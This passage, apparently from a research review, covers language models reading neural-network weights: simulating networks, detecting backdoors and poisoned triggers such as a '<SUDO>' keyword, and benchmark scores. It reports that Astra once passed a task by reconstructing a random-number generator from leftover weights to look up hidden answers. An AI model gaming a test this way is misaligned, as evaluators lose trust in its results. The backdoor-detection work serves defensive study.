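General-purpose models may have had too little training in reading weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read transformers with about 2,000. They turned each row of a weight matrix into a token, labelled it with the matrix it came from, and kept supplying new networks so that the model couldn't memorise them.

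The language model first had to predict a network's output from its weights. When it had to simulate a whole MLP layer at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%. It had learned to guess from the layer's input, which the layer adds to its own result, instead of using the weights. A classifier that used only the input scored 45.1%.

Kabra and colleagues then had the reader multiply by one weight matrix at a time, while ordinary code applied the nonlinear functions and normalisation between those steps. Accuracy rose to 99%. The reader could learn each multiplication but not how to chain several in one pass. Ahmed's tests on a general-purpose model pointed to a similar weakness.

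A second reader looked for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. It was trained on networks that had harmless oddities but no backdoors. Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a network with a backdoor as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The other detector uses statistics that Kabra and colleagues chose by hand and computed from the attention weights.

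| Backdoor | Trained reader | Statistical detector |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the first position | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| The same, trained to evade statistical detectors | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| The same, with a much fainter trace in the weights | 0.774 | 0.445 |
| Trigger at the last position | 0.744 | 0.516 |

The statistical detector did slightly better on the type of backdoor it suits best, but the trained reader did well on all four. The trained reader is far from practical use, though. In a separate test on the first type alone, it caught 94% of the backdoors at a setting that also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, more than 95% of the networks it flagged would be clean.

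Starting from the reader that could simulate networks made detection worse overall (0.73 instead of 0.81). Spotting an unusual pattern evidently takes different abilities from working out what a network computes.

### Are the numbers the problem, or the training?

Language models can read some networks almost perfectly. Goworek and colleagues had Astra write a network from scratch to play Breakout, then gave its weights to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in separate sessions. Both models could use Python but could not run the network. Each translated the weights into a short program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

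Only about 4% of the weights in that network are nonzero, and its neurons act as on/off switches. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights. A long list of numbers can therefore be readable. The difficulty comes more from how training spreads a computation across the weights, which is also why researchers have tried to decompose networks or train sparse ones.

A much larger test supports this. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave Astra 1,461 problems that involved reading, repairing or building small networks. Astra could write code and run a network up to 50 times, but it couldn't train anything. It solved 83% of the problems, including all 448 in which the weights and the task description alone determined the answer.

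In one of these, Astra had to calculate how many steps a network with six internal counters would take before its outputs repeated. The answer could exceed 10<sup>13</sup>, far too many steps to simulate. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and used a theorem about remainders to combine the periods. (Two counters with periods 4 and 6, for example, return to their starting point together every 12 steps.) It solved all 20 versions without running the network.

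Of the 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights, and in the other two Astra had to write a photo classifier from class names alone. In 228 of the failures, the answer depended on real data that Astra couldn't see. One such task was to name the shuffled outputs of a classifier for 12 pet breeds. Given three of the names or none, Astra succeeded in 2 of 12 cases. It compared the outputs' weights to judge which breeds looked alike, so swapping two similar breeds was enough to make it fail.

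An early version of that task had seemed much easier, and Astra passed it in four of five attempts. Some weights still had their starting values, and Astra had used them to reconstruct the random-number generator and look up the hidden answers, so its correct answers came from the weights but not from anything the network had learned. Once the researchers removed this clue, Astra passed none of five attempts.

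Later models may overcome these failures. On 30 problems chosen from those where Astra had done worst, Astra had solved 13, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 29. Choosing the hardest cases exaggerates the improvement, because some of Astra's failures would have been bad luck. Even so, on the 15 problems that involved unseen photographs, the number solved rose from 1 to 14, which is too large an increase to dismiss.

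### How large a network can a language model read?

Progress on the original game networks was also fast. According to Goworek and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, was right about 28 of 29 game and image networks. Willison found that the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, running on a laptop, could name three of the games with one attempt at each. But when Goworek and colleagues gave it 33 attempts per game, it was right only 38% of the time, compared with 15% on shuffled weights.

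In the second benchmark, Marasini and colleagues gave language models ten reading tasks in which they could analyse the weights with code but not run the network. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.928 out of 1, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.744, and DeepSeek v4-flash averaged 0.470. The benchmark as a whole includes networks with up to 7 billion parameters, but these averages don't show how well the models read the largest networks.

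All three Claude models did about as well as guessing, scoring between 0.485 and 0.500, at distinguishing a blocked ability from one the network had never learned. Telling these apart requires knowing what the network could do after a small change.

Goworek and colleagues also tried reading larger networks without code. They gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters, one of which they had trained to write gibberish whenever the keyword "\<SUDO\>" appeared in its input. When the poisoned examples had been mixed in throughout training, Astra identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs. It found that some rare tokens had trained embeddings in one model and seemingly untouched ones in the other.

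Astra took those tokens for the trigger, but they had probably appeared in the gibberish that the model learned to write. When the poison came only in extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, which is not clearly better than chance. It mostly concluded that the model had learned to stop too early. It never found the keyword in either case. A warning that the weights look odd could give someone checking a model's safety a useful reason to investigate, but it would not show what the model does or which input to test.
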